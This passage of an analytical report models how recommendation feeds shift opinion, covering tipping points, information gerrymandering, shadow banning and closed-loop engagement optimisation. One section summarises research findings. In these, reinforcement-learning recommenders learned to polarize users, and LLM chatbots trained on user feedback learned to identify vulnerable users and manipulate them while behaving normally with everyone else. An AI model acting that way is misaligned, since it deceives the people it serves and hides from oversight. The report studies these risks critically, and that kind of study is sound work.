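People can also drop contacts who disagree with them. In *Zealotry Effects on Opinion Dynamics in the Adaptive Voter Model*, Klamser, Wiedermann and colleagues (2017) simulated 800 people who either copied a contact's opinion or replaced that contact with someone like-minded. When people replaced contacts less than about 45% of the time, eight zealots spread their opinion to roughly 98% of the population. Above that rate, the network broke into small like-minded groups and the zealots won over far fewer people. Giving each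 zealot 20 extra links helped them win over more.

A small change in how readily people unfollow one another can therefore have a large effect on zealots' influence. Unfollowing may protect people less from a feed optimizer, since the system still ranks their feed after they unfollow an account.

### The 10% tipping point

A *committed minority* is a group of zealots who share an opinion. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) asked how large such a minority must be to reverse a consensus. They used a version of the naming game, a model of how people come to agree on what to call something.

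Each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. A randomly chosen speaker voices one of their opinions to a listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop the other one. Otherwise, the listener adds it. Suppose Ben holds only B and hears A from a zealot. He now holds both, and if he hears A again before anything else happens, he drops B.

At first everyone except the zealots holds B. According to the paper's equations, if 5% of the population are zealots, 89% end up holding only B and less than 1% convert to A. When the share of zealots is just below the tipping point of about 9.8%, 65% of the population still hold only B. Just above it, everyone ends up with A. An analyst who estimated the effect of 10% zealots by doubling the effect of 5% would miss this change.

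The time needed to replace the old opinion changes just as sharply at the tipping point. Below that point, the time grows exponentially with the size of the population, so in a large city the old opinion would last practically forever. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population.

The 10% figure depends on the details. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), the threshold can be anywhere from 10% to 40% if people differ in commitment. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) reports that a smaller minority is enough when everyone else is divided among more opinions. But Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found that a threshold still existed when they varied how readily people speak up and how firmly people hold an opinion.

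Whether a tipping point exists also depends on the opposition. *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, by Sreenivasan, Xie and colleagues, models zealots on both sides. When the two groups of zealots are the same size, the abrupt switch between two stable outcomes disappears once each group exceeds about 16.2% of the population. If a fifth of the city will always support the charge and another fifth will always oppose it, this model has no tipping point for a feed to exploit.

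### The 25% tipping point in an experiment

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea on 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed them a picture of a face, and both typed a name for it. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Nobody knew their group's size or whom they were playing with.

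Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers' confederates then began promoting a different one and never gave it up. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, they failed, and on average only 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the other five, where they made up between 25% and 31%, most of the other players switched, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

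The largest minority that failed was 21%, so the threshold under these conditions appears to lie between 21% and 25%. Ten groups are enough to show that large minorities did better than small ones, but too few to locate the threshold more precisely.

#### Why the numbers differ

The experiment's own model is nearly the same as the one with the 10% threshold, except in how people choose what to say. In the naming game, Ben can convert after hearing the new opinion twice. Centola and colleagues assume that people remember the last 12 names they heard and use the most common one, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. With this rule, the threshold is 24.2%.

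To switch, a player must hear the new name at least seven times out of 12. If only the confederates use it, the chance of this is about 0.07% when they make up 15% of the group and 1.4% when they make up 25%. The chance rises about 20-fold even though the minority is less than twice as large. Each player who switches then makes others more likely to switch.

The threshold rises from just over 10% if people remember four interactions to about 40% if they remember 100. It falls below 10% if people like the new name twice as much as the old one. In sparse networks, it drops slightly but stays above 20%.

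A feed could help a minority past the threshold by making it look larger. Suppose a tenth of users are committed and everyone posts equally often. If the feed shows committed users' posts three times as often as other people's, those posts make up 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, of what everyone sees. If people judge what is normal from their feed, the 10% minority might have the same effect as a 25% minority. Neither the 10% model nor the experiment included a ranking system, so this is only a possibility to test.

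### Whether names tell us about politics

RPI's *Minority Rules* (2011), a press release from the researchers' university, soon applied the 10% result to politics, giving the uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt as apparent examples. Communications of the ACM quoted Boleslaw Szymanski, a co-author of the paper, as saying that the result applied to political views. Yet the paper recommends the model mainly for cases where people lose little by changing their opinion, or change it without deliberating.

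The experiment is also very different from politics. The players had no reason to care which name won, they had used the old one only for a short time, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. Someone who opposes the congestion charge because they drive to work every day still has that reason after their neighbours change their minds. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal and that emotional commitment can create further resistance. When they added a preference for the old convention to their model, a minority could still tip the group, but it had to be somewhat larger.

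The result probably carries over better to what people say in public. If supporters of the charge keep quiet because they expect disapproval, whether each person speaks up depends on what others seem to think, much as the choice of name does. A feed that made support look common could then suddenly increase the number of people who express it. This might change the debate without changing many votes, since people voting in secret have no reason to match their neighbours.

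For private beliefs about policy, I would first use the models that include starting opinions and treat tipping as a separate scenario. A feed can do harm below both the 10% and 25% thresholds, because a proportional shift in opinion can decide a close vote without any tipping.

### Shifts that outlast the push

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a temporary change to the feed has no lasting effect. Models with several stable states don't guarantee this.

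Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues (2025) study such a model in *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention*. Opinions can be positive or negative, with no limit on their strength. People with similar views reinforce one another and ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. Without contact, everyone drifts back to neutral. The population can end up neutral, split into two camps, or almost entirely on one side.

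In a simulation, a network of 400 people started out split into two camps. Temporarily removing 20% of the links moved nearly everyone to one side, and they stayed there after the links came back. Temporarily weakening all interactions by 20% had the same effect.

The paper's simplified equations show why. With the simulation's settings, the camps sit at about 0.43 and −0.43, a gap of 0.86. People ignore anyone more than 0.70 away, so neither camp influences the other. If reinforcement is cut by a fifth, both camps drift towards neutral. Without contact they would settle 0.53 apart, but once the gap falls below 0.70 they start to influence each other. A slight imbalance is then enough for one side to win everyone over. With contact restored, opinions settle at a strength of about 1.0, more than twice as extreme as before. By the same calculation, a 10% cut would have no lasting effect.

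A platform can choose which side wins by weakening some links more than others, but not by weakening all links equally. When Hata and colleagues weakened links among supporters by 20% and all other links by 10%, the opponents won. This also worked on a real network of Twitter followers, although the opinions were simulated. Once one side had won, restoring two camps required an outside force, such as propaganda aimed at a large part of the population.

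The intervention is worrying because it contains no message. A platform might reduce contact to calm an argument and unintentionally make the population more extreme. But the model leaves out people's own starting opinions, which would tend to pull the two camps apart again. The field experiments discussed later address whether changes to real feeds have lasting effects.

### Information gerrymandering

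A feed can also affect a vote by changing who sees whom, even if everyone remains equally visible. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) call this *information gerrymandering*, after the drawing of voting districts to favour one party.

Suppose 12 yellow and 12 purple voters each see how six others intend to vote. The network could show 16 of the voters four yellows and two purples, and the other eight voters one yellow and five purples. Each party then appears 72 times in total, but two-thirds of the voters see a yellow majority. More than half of purple's appearances go to the other eight voters, which is more than it needs for a majority among them.

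If everyone were equally stubborn and averaged what they saw, this arrangement wouldn't move the overall average, because each voter could still be seen by exactly six others. The arrangement matters when people instead respond to which side seems to be winning.

The researchers tested this on 2,520 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each game lasted four minutes and split 24 players, including any bots, into two equal parties. Players could keep changing their vote while watching a poll of the players they were linked to. They earned the most if their own party got more than 60% of the final vote, a quarter as much if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. This gave them a reason to switch sides when their own party seemed to be losing.

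| Arrangement | Average vote for the favoured party | Games in which either party won |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | no party favoured | 55% |
| Links favouring one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six zealot bots favouring one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly seeing their own side | no party favoured | 15% |
| Zealot bots placed equally for both parties | no party favoured | 0% |

The 95% interval for the average vote was 53% to 60% when links favoured one party and 51% to 55% with the six bots. The bots shifted the vote, but the favoured party didn't win significantly more games. Six bots are a quarter of a group of 24, which would be a large share on any platform. Their clearest effect was to prevent agreement, especially when both sides had them.

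A shift of seven percentage points would decide many elections, but these players had no real political loyalties and earned nothing if the group failed to agree. In this model, people who would rather see deadlock than a win for the other side act as zealots, whose votes don't change whatever the polls show. The experiment is good evidence that the arrangement of links can affect a vote on its own, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a real election.

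### Signs that a proportional model is unsafe

A small test can easily miss a tipping point, as the naming game shows. The analyst therefore needs evidence from pushes about as strong as the feed could deliver, and should look for these signs:

- People gain from matching one another, as they do with names, manners or what seems acceptable to say in public.
- Doubling the push doesn't double the effect. With a feed share of 25%, tilting posts by 0.1 and then by 0.2 should eventually move the average by 0.025 and 0.05. If the second shift is 0.01 or 0.15, the model is wrong.
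- Moderate posts move people more than extreme ones, or extreme posts move them the wrong way.
- Opinions form two camps with few people between them, and the camps rarely listen to each other.
- Opinions stay where they are after a temporary change to the feed has ended, even after people have had time to drift back.
- Opinions take longer to settle after a disturbance, or the time they take varies more. Klamser and colleagues used this variation to locate the point at which their network broke apart.
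- Changing who sees whom alters the result, although each side gets the same total exposure.

If any of these signs appears, the feed share may still be a fair estimate for small pushes. For larger ones, the analyst should run a model that includes the relevant threshold, testing several plausible values for it with the strongest push the feed could deliver. If the population tips under some of those values but not others, it is better to report the two outcomes separately, because their average would be an outcome the model never produces.

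## Identifying what a feed can change and what it is rewarded for

How strongly a feed can shift opinion depends on what its ranking system controls, and the direction depends on the score its designers chose. So far in this report, the feed has mostly acted through $u$, the stance of the posts it shows. It can also hide posts, write its own, and change whose posts people see.

| What the feed changes | Where it enters the model | What limits it |
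|---|---|---|
| Which posts each user sees | $u$ | The feed share and the range of posts available |
| Whose posts each user sees | $W$ | The weight people give one another and the range of their opinions |
| Whose posts it hides | $W$, with the lost weight going to people who remain visible | The same, plus conversation outside the app |
| Posts the system writes itself | $u$, and perhaps $\beta$ | Whether people read and believe them |

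A feed that only ranks existing posts can rarely show stances from the whole scale. If posts about the congestion charge run from 0.2 to 0.8 and the feed share is 25%, the feed can move the average across a range of 0.15 instead of 0.25. A system that writes its own posts could supply the missing stances. If readers also gave its posts more weight, so that β rose from 0.1 to 0.15 while θ stayed at 0.3, the range would grow to a third of the scale.

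Friends' posts also reach people through the feed, so an analyst has to count their influence in either $u$ or $W$, but not both.

### Choosing whose posts people see

Changing $W$ can move opinion without any new message. Suppose half the city starts at 0.7 (supporters) and half at 0.3 (opponents). Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.4, so they give their starting opinion a weight of 0.4 and what they see from other residents a weight of 0.6. If everyone is equally visible, the average settles at 0.50. If supporters are twice as visible as opponents, it settles at 0.54. If opponents disappear from view, it settles at 0.62, and the opponents themselves end up slightly in favour, at 0.54.

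In this example nobody can end up above 0.7, the most favourable starting opinion, because the feed only redistributes views that people already hold. A real feed controls only part of $W$, since people also talk at home and at work.

*Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) studies a platform that adjusts these weights so that users see more of what they agree with. Each time opinions settle, the platform changes the weights to reduce disagreement between linked users, while keeping each user's total interaction the same. In one simulated network, changing 20% of the link weight raised polarization by 180%, and changing 30% raised it by 260%. In networks of about 550 users each, polarization rose about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter when the platform could change up to 50% of the link weight.

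Polarization here means the sum of everyone's squared distances from the average opinion. The average stays fixed, as it does in the model with mutual ties that Gionis and colleagues use.

The multiples are so large partly because polarization starts close to zero. Chitra and Musco analyse two equal groups that start at opposite ends of the scale. If each person has about $k$ links to the other group, the groups settle at a distance from the midpoint of roughly

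$$\frac{0.5}{2k+1}$$

on the scale from 0 to 1. With ten such links each, they settle at 0.476 and 0.524. With only one, they settle at 0.33 and 0.67. Polarization has risen 49-fold, although each group has moved by only 0.14.

A change like this can still decide a vote. Suppose 60% of residents start at 0.4 and 40% start at 0.9. If the two groups are in close contact, everyone settles near the average of 0.60 and the charge wins easily. If the feed separates them completely, the average is still 0.60, but the charge loses by 60 to 40.

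The platform's score in this model rewards lower disagreement, but disagreement in the Reddit network rose unless the platform could change at least about 70% of the link weight, because users' opinions moved apart after each adjustment. Chitra and Musco also found that a small change to the score prevented most of the polarization and raised disagreement by at most 5%, so much of the harm came from a detail of the score.

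#### Adding links

Biondi and colleagues reversed majorities by suggesting new accounts to follow. With everyone's stubbornness set to 0.2, the number of new links needed varied widely between their three real networks.

| Network | Users | Links added | New links per user, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 553 | 5% | 1.6 |
| Political blogs | 1,224 | 11% | 1.7 |
| Twitter | 548 | 27% | 3.6 |

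The Reddit network needed the fewest partly because its median was already close to the halfway line. Two to four new accounts per user is a sizable addition, since each follower in these networks started with only about 13 to 32 links.

The result also depends on who is stubborn. In the Twitter network, the people who favoured the target side tended to be well connected. When Biondi and colleagues made well-connected users easier to sway, none of their methods reversed the majority. When they made those users more stubborn, several methods succeeded with fewer links than before. An estimate of how much a feed could shift opinion through links could therefore be far too high or too low if it assumes everyone is equally stubborn.

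### Hiding posts

Platforms sometimes limit how many people see an account's posts without telling its owner, which is called shadow banning. Chen and Zaman (2024) simulated this on real networks in *Shaping Opinions in Social Networks with Shadow Banning* and found that a platform could use it to move opinions in a chosen direction and to raise or lower polarization. A policy designed to push opinion one way could also look neutral from outside. Counting how many of each side's posts a platform hides is therefore a weak check, because the effect also depends on who would have read them.

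Hiding posts has a further effect if people use their feeds to judge what others think. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (Chitiva and Hernández, 2026) models users who want to act on their own views but also to act like everyone else. The platform knows which side each user leans towards and decides who sees whose posts, but it can't change what the posts say. The paper proves that collective action is highest when everyone sees the posts of users who lean one way and nobody sees the other side's, and lowest when the platform does the reverse.

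The range depends on what people assume about posts they can't see. Suppose half the city leans towards the charge, 80% of that half's posts support it, and 80% of the other half's posts oppose it. In truth, half of all posts are supportive. In the model, users treat an unseen post as average, with a 50% chance of being supportive. If the feed hides every opponent's posts, users estimate that

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 65\%$$

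of posts are supportive. If it hides every supporter's posts instead, the estimate is 35%. If people knew which side the feed was hiding, they would expect the missing posts to be mostly hostile, and the estimate would return to 50%. Much of the power in this model therefore comes from users not knowing how the platform chooses, and disclosure would reduce it.

Chitiva and Hernández also prove that collective action depends only on how many people read each post, not on who reads it. Who read what did matter in the information gerrymandering experiment, because its players reacted to which side was ahead, whereas users in Chitiva and Hernández's model adjust in proportion to what they read. An auditor who can only count readers would detect the kind of tilt that Chitiva and Hernández study but could miss gerrymandering.

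### Feeds that react to clicks

Most of these examples fix the feed's stance in advance. In a *closed-loop* model, the feed instead chooses posts based on what people click, which depends on opinions that earlier posts have influenced.

#### One user

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) presents one of the first closed-loop models, according to Davidson and Ye. The model has a single user and a feed that shows only posts at the two extremes, mostly whichever kind the user has clicked more often. On the scale from 0 to 1, the user's chance of clicking a post that fully supports the charge equals their opinion, and their chance of clicking one that fully opposes it is 1 minus their opinion.

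Ben starts at 0.60, so he clicks 60% of supportive posts and 40% of hostile ones, and the feed soon shows him mainly support. For simplicity, assume it shows him only support. With a stubbornness of 0.3, a feed weight of 0.1 and the remaining weight on his own current opinion, he moves to 0.64 after one round and settles at 0.70. He then clicks 70% of what he sees. A neighbour who starts at 0.40 sees only hostile posts and settles at 0.30. The gap between them has doubled from 0.20 to 0.40, although nobody designed the feed to change anyone's mind.

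This loop strengthens the side each person already leans towards, so on its own it can't flip a majority. The effect also stops growing, because people's starting opinions limit how far they move. Someone who starts at exactly 0.50 has no lean to strengthen, so a few chance clicks at the beginning decide whether that person ends at 0.375 or 0.625.

#### A network

Sprenger and colleagues extend the loop to a network, with a feed that shows everyone the same stance. People are more likely to engage with a post the closer it is to their own opinion, so the best stance for the next round is the average of everyone's current opinions. The paper compares a feed that follows this rule with one that uses an exact model of how people influence one another to plan 50 rounds ahead.

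Across 1,000 simulated networks of 20 users, planning ahead always improved engagement, but only slightly. In the sparsest networks, each feed changed the average user's settled opinion by about 0.5%, while the largest change for any one user was over 90%. These percentages are relative to the opinion the user would have held without a feed. A change from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as 100%, so the maximum is a poor measure of how far that user's opinion moved. The paper also proves that both feeds keep settled opinions within the range of the starting ones.

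One of the paper's examples shows how such a feed can do harm by accident. One user has an extreme opinion and never changes it, and nobody else listens to that user. Both feeds still pull the others towards the extremist, because a single stance has to suit everyone, including the extremist.

The same thing happens to Ana and Ben if we add Cleo, a zealot at 0 whom they both ignore. Their feed weight is 0.1, as before, and their average starting opinion is 0.40.

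| Stubbornness of Ana and Ben | Their average without a feed | With a feed that matches current opinions | With a feed that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

A feed that plans ahead shifts Ana's and Ben's opinions further than one that doesn't, because it gains by bringing them closer to the extremist, whose opinion won't change. The difference is small when Ana and Ben are fairly stubborn and larger when they are less so. In the paper's example, where everyone but the extremist had a stubbornness below 0.1, planning ahead increased the average shift by about 25%.

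Cleo has this effect only because all three see the same stance. A feed that matched each person separately would leave Ana and Ben's average at 0.40. Sprenger and colleagues point out that platforms often group similar users together, so real feeds are somewhere in between.

#### Opinions that grow without limit

A 2026 proof shows what can happen if the score rewards engagement too heavily. In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, 0 is a neutral opinion and engagement is the opinion multiplied by the stance of the post. The score also includes penalties for extreme opinions, for moving people away from where they would otherwise have settled, and for showing strong posts. If $E$ is the weight on engagement, $P$ the combined weight on the two opinion penalties and $S$ the weight on the penalty for strong posts, the design is safe when

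$$P > \frac{E^2}{4S}$$

Doubling the reward for engagement therefore requires four times the penalty on opinions. For example, suppose both penalty weights are 1 and the opinion and the post both equal $k$. The penalties add up to $2k^2$ and the reward is $Ek^2$. With $E = 1$, the score is highest at $k = 0$. With $E = 3$, the reward exceeds the penalties by $k^2$, so making both the opinion and the post more extreme always raises the score.

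In two of the paper's three examples, the feed with the best score lets the user's opinions grow more extreme without limit. In the third, no best feed exists. All three examples have one user, two topics and no limit on how extreme a post can be. On a real platform, the growth would stop at the most extreme posts available, and the user's stubbornness would keep their opinions less extreme than those posts. The proof is better read as a warning that a badly weighted score can favour the most extreme opinions than as a forecast that users will come to hold them.

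### How much the feed has to know

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, point out that the best possible controller may need the opinions of the whole network to choose a single person's recommendation. They also design controllers that use only local information, though these perform less well. The difficulty of building a feed that knows everyone's opinions and contacts may therefore offer little reassurance.

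Other work suggests a feed can do well with much less information. In *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024) built a recommender that can't observe opinions or links while it runs. It estimates each user's opinion from their clicks, makes small random changes to the posts it shows, and learns from the response how a post shown to one user affects the others. Its score rewards clicks and penalises extreme opinions.

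Besides clicks, the system needs training data from 500 trials before it starts. In each trial, users see posts with a fixed stance for 100 rounds and then state their opinion. The test had only 15 users. The system has to estimate how the posts shown to each user affect every user, which takes 225 numbers in this test and would take a trillion for a million users.

But using the network added little engagement, the part of the score that companies care about most. A simpler version that treated each user separately got only about 1.3% less engagement, while polarization was roughly 9% higher. A platform that wants clicks therefore has little reason to map who influences whom, and the lack of a map does little to protect users. The platform has more reason to make one if it wants to limit polarization.

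Not knowing how easily people are swayed isn't a major obstacle either. *On Online Control of Opinion Dynamics* (Paul, Cruz Juarez and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner who alternates between estimating this and pushing people towards a target. Better estimates speed up the process, but the planner can reach the target without exact ones. The planner must still know everyone's current opinion and how people influence one another. More importantly, complete success again depends on people not staying attached to their starting opinions. If people are stubborn, better information would help a feed reach the limits of its influence sooner but wouldn't extend them.

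### Whether a feed would shift opinions without being told to

Ben's feed moved him from 0.60 to 0.70 by showing him the posts he was most likely to click. Some researchers go further and argue that a system rewarded for engagement could learn to change people because doing so makes them engage more. Ben clicks 60% of supportive posts at first and 70% once he has settled, so a system whose reward included his future clicks would gain from moving him.

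Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. A system trained to predict what people will click can improve its score either by predicting better or by making people easier to predict. Its designers usually intend only the first, but the score rewards both.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply the argument to political content. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. In their simulation, a recommender trained this way learned to polarize users with its early recommendations because it could then satisfy them more reliably later.

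In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) also argue that training for long-term engagement creates an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They propose predicting these shifts before a system is deployed and penalising those that depart from a baseline considered safe, such as how users' preferences would have changed without the system's interference. In their simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still generated engagement.

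#### The short-horizon objection

A common objection is that many ranking systems optimize only for immediate responses. They estimate how likely a user is to click, comment on or watch each available post, and put the highest-scoring posts first. Such a system isn't rewarded for clicks the user makes next month because of what they read today, so its objective doesn't favor giving up a click now to change the user in ways that would produce more clicks later.

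This is a good objection to the claim that every engagement feed is optimized to change its users, but a feed can change them without being optimized to do so. Ben's feed moved him to 0.70 without taking future effects into account.

The objection also considers only the ranking system, not how companies choose between versions of a feed. They test several versions on different groups of users for weeks and keep the one that gets the most engagement. This can favor a version that happens to make its users easier to engage, even though the ranking system only predicts the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested a similar idea with simple programs designed to maximize only immediate reward. When an outer training process compared several programs and copied the most successful, some learned to give up immediate reward for more later.

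The strength of this pressure depends on how much engagement there is to gain. In the simulations by Sprenger and colleagues, a feed with perfect knowledge of the network gained only marginally from planning ahead, except when an extremist was present. A real company would have to detect such gains among many other differences between versions, and a test that ended early would miss most of them. Ben's clicks, for example, have risen only from 60% to 64% after one round. So selection by testing could favour feeds that change people, but on this evidence the pressure is probably weak.

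#### Recent tests

Researchers have tested for similar behaviour in language models, which matter here because a feed could use them to write posts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to get good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with the rest, so the manipulation could easily be missed in an average over all users.

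El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. On a social media task, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with about 189% more disinformation, all of it unrequested. The training rewarded whatever the audience preferred and did not reward falsehood as such.

Both studies show that a system can learn harmful ways of pleasing people without being told to. Because the audiences were simulated, the studies don't show that it would change real people's opinions on an issue. Neither study involved ranking posts that people had written.

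#### What real users engage with

The closed-loop models above assume that people engage with what they agree with. A study of 715 X users, published in PNAS in August 2026, found that their feeds promoted posts that went against their values. This is hard to reconcile with a feed that only shows people what they agree with, but it would make sense if users often reply to posts that annoy them.

The difference can reverse the predicted effect. Suppose Ben seldom comments on posts that support the charge but often argues with those that attack it. A feed rewarded for comments then shows him only attacks, and the averaging model predicts that he settles at 0.45, against the charge, instead of at 0.70, in favor of it. The model may be wrong, since people may ignore or react against posts far from their own view, as we saw with bounded confidence. Either way, an analyst has to find out what people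 on the platform respond to before deciding which way its feed shifts opinion.

The PNAS finding is about what people saw, and a post can conflict with someone's values without changing their mind. But the finding weakens one defence of engagement ranking, that it merely gives people what they want.

### How ranking changes what people write

So far we have assumed that the supply of posts is fixed. But people notice which of their posts get a response, and many want more of it. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. A feed that shows some kinds of post to more people could therefore lead users to write more of them.

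This can make a fixed tilt grow. Suppose supporters and opponents of the charge each write 50 posts a day, and the feed shows each supportive post to twice as many people. Supportive posts then make up

$$\frac{50 \times 2}{50 \times 2 + 50} = 67\%$$

of what residents see. If supporters are encouraged by the response and opponents lose heart, so that they write 60 and 40 posts a day, the share rises to 75%. The ranking rule hasn't changed.

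An analyst could easily miss the ranking's effect on what people post. Comparing the ranked feed with the same posts in chronological order would show only the difference between 75% and 60%, although the share would have been 50% without the ranking. An experiment that gives a few users an unranked feed has the same problem, because those users still read posts by people who write for the ranked one.

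The growth has limits, since people have only so much time to write and some will post regardless of the response. The response may also change what people say more than what they think. A supporter who writes angrier posts because they get more likes isn't necessarily a firmer supporter. But other users see the posts and not the private opinion, so only the posts matter for $W$ and $u$.

### Side effect, pursued goal or owner's choice

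A feed can shift opinion in three ways. The shift is a *side effect* if the system ranks posts only by the immediate response it predicts. It is a *pursued goal* if the system has learned to choose posts for the change they cause in people, because that change raises its score later. It is an *owner's choice* if someone at the company decides which opinions to promote.

An example shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose residents' starting opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the feed share is 25%, and residents don't influence one another. Their clicks follow the same rule as Ben's, and the feed shows each resident either complete support or complete opposition. A click on a supportive post is worth 20% more to the company than a click on an opposing one, perhaps because it leads to a longer visit.

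| What decides the posts | Average opinion | Residents in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Next click, all clicks worth the same | 0.500 | 50% |
| Next click, supportive posts worth 20% more (side effect) | 0.511 | 55% |
| Clicks after opinions have settled, supportive posts worth 20% more (pursued goal) | 0.519 | 58% |
| An owner who wants the charge to pass | 0.625 | 67% |

For a resident whose opinion starts at 0.45, a hostile post is worth slightly more on the next click than a supportive one (0.55 against 1.2 × 0.45 = 0.54). A feed that optimizes only for the next click therefore shows hostile posts, and the resident settles at 0.34, where each hostile post is worth 0.66. If the feed shows supportive posts instead, the resident settles at 0.59, where each supportive post is worth about 0.71. A feed that also optimizes for later clicks therefore shows supportive posts despite the small initial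 loss, and this changes the resident's side.

Only people who start between about 0.42 and 0.45 get different posts because the feed looks ahead. In this example, an engagement feed does most of its harm without looking ahead, and an owner with a preference can do far more than either kind of engagement feed. The proportions would change with other numbers, but the order of the last two rows can't change for the average, because an owner can always use the feed's full range.

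Each cause also requires different evidence. If the shift is a side effect, changing the score, for example to reward ratings instead of comments, should change or reverse it. If the system is pursuing the shift as a goal, it would choose some posts that it predicts will do poorly now but that lead to more engagement later. If the owner chose the shift, there may be a trace in the code or in internal messages, and engagement will usually fall somewhat because the feed no longer shows what gets the best response.

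We can't tell from what users see whether a company is tilting opinion on purpose. Chitiva and Hernández cite a field experiment in which X's feed algorithm promoted conservative content, but a feed designed only to increase replies would do the same if conservative posts drew more of them. The line between deliberate and accidental influence can also blur. A company that learns the score its feed maximizes is tilting opinion, and leaves that score unchanged, has made a choice, even if the tilt began as an accident.

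## Measuring stubbornness and testing the models on people

With a feed weight of 0.02, the feed share is 9% if stubbornness (θ) is 0.2 and 50% if it is 0.02. Estimating a feed's power therefore requires a good measurement of θ and evidence that real people behave roughly as the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts. Proskurnikov and Tempo observed in 2017 that researchers had proposed many models but rigorously analysed only a few, and had paid even less attention to testing them in experiments.

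### Asking people who influenced them

The most direct way to measure stubbornness is the chips experiment described in the first section. Members of a small group privately write down their opinions before and after a discussion, then divide 100 chips to show who influenced them. Each person's chips give one row of $W$. Researchers also use the fraction each person keeps as that person's stubbornness, so the model has no parameters left to adjust.

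Suppose Ana, who starts at 0.20, keeps 60 chips and gives Ben 40. Ben, who starts at 0.60, keeps 80 and gives Ana 20. There is no feed, so Ana's settled opinion satisfies

$$x_{\text{Ana}} = 0.6\times0.20 + 0.4\,(0.6\,x_{\text{Ana}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{Ben}})$$

The 60 chips determine both the weight on Ana's starting opinion and, within the remaining 0.4, the weight on her current opinion. Solving Ana's and Ben's equations together predicts final opinions of 0.28 for Ana and 0.58 for Ben. The researchers compare these predictions with the opinions the two wrote down after the discussion.

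Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Assessing the Model*, tested the method on groups of two, three and four people. They compared it with a simpler rule, in which everyone ends up at the average of the group's initial opinions. They also calculated the stubbornness values that best fit people's opinions and checked these against the chips people had kept.

Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, ran a longer experiment with 30 groups of four students. Each group discussed 15 dilemmas, such as whether to put an inheritance into safe investments or risky ones. Each student's opinion was the lowest level of confidence, from 0 to 100%, at which they would choose the riskier option. The correlation between predicted and actual final opinions was 0.872, where 1 would be a perfect match.

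Final opinions are easy to predict when people hardly change their minds, so predicting how far people moved is a better test of the model. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.811, which means the model accounted for about two-thirds of the variation. That is a good result for a model with no fitted parameters.

But the students divided their chips after the discussion, when they already knew how far their opinions had moved. A student who had been persuaded by Ben would tend to give him a lot of chips. The experiment is therefore good evidence that weighted averaging can describe a discussion in retrospect, but much weaker evidence that it could have predicted the outcome.

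#### How stubborn people were

On average, the students kept about 64 of their 100 chips, for a stubbornness of 0.64. The averages that Friedkin and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.3, so some students kept nearly all their chips and others kept few. Other laboratory experiments have typically measured stubbornness between 0.5 and 0.7.

The students may have been slightly less stubborn than their chips suggest. Among students with the same initial opinion, each extra point of predicted change came with about 1.16 points of actual change.

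The model also doesn't easily account for the 63% of discussions that ended in exact agreement. If four people start with four different opinions, it produces exact agreement only when one is fully stubborn and the other three aren't stubborn at all. The researchers had put the groups under either high or low pressure to agree, so some students may have written down the group's answer without fully believing it.

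Combining a stubbornness of 0.64 with a feed weight of 0.02 gives a feed share of only 3%. This should not reassure us, because the feed share depends on how much weight people give their starting opinion compared with posts on a screen. The chips measure how much weight people give it compared with three people talking to them face to face, and no one in these experiments was looking at a feed.

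#### A test with tighter limits

Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, used the same method with 80 people in 23 groups. Each group planned a sailing trip and had to agree on what percentage of its food should be carbohydrate, protein and fat. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.978 with people's final answers, but this overstates the model's accuracy. The rules required at least 45% carbohydrate and at most 35% each of protein and fat, so predicting the same sensible mix for everyone would also have produced a high correlation. For changes in people's answers, the correlation was 0.829, close to the figure for the students' dilemmas.

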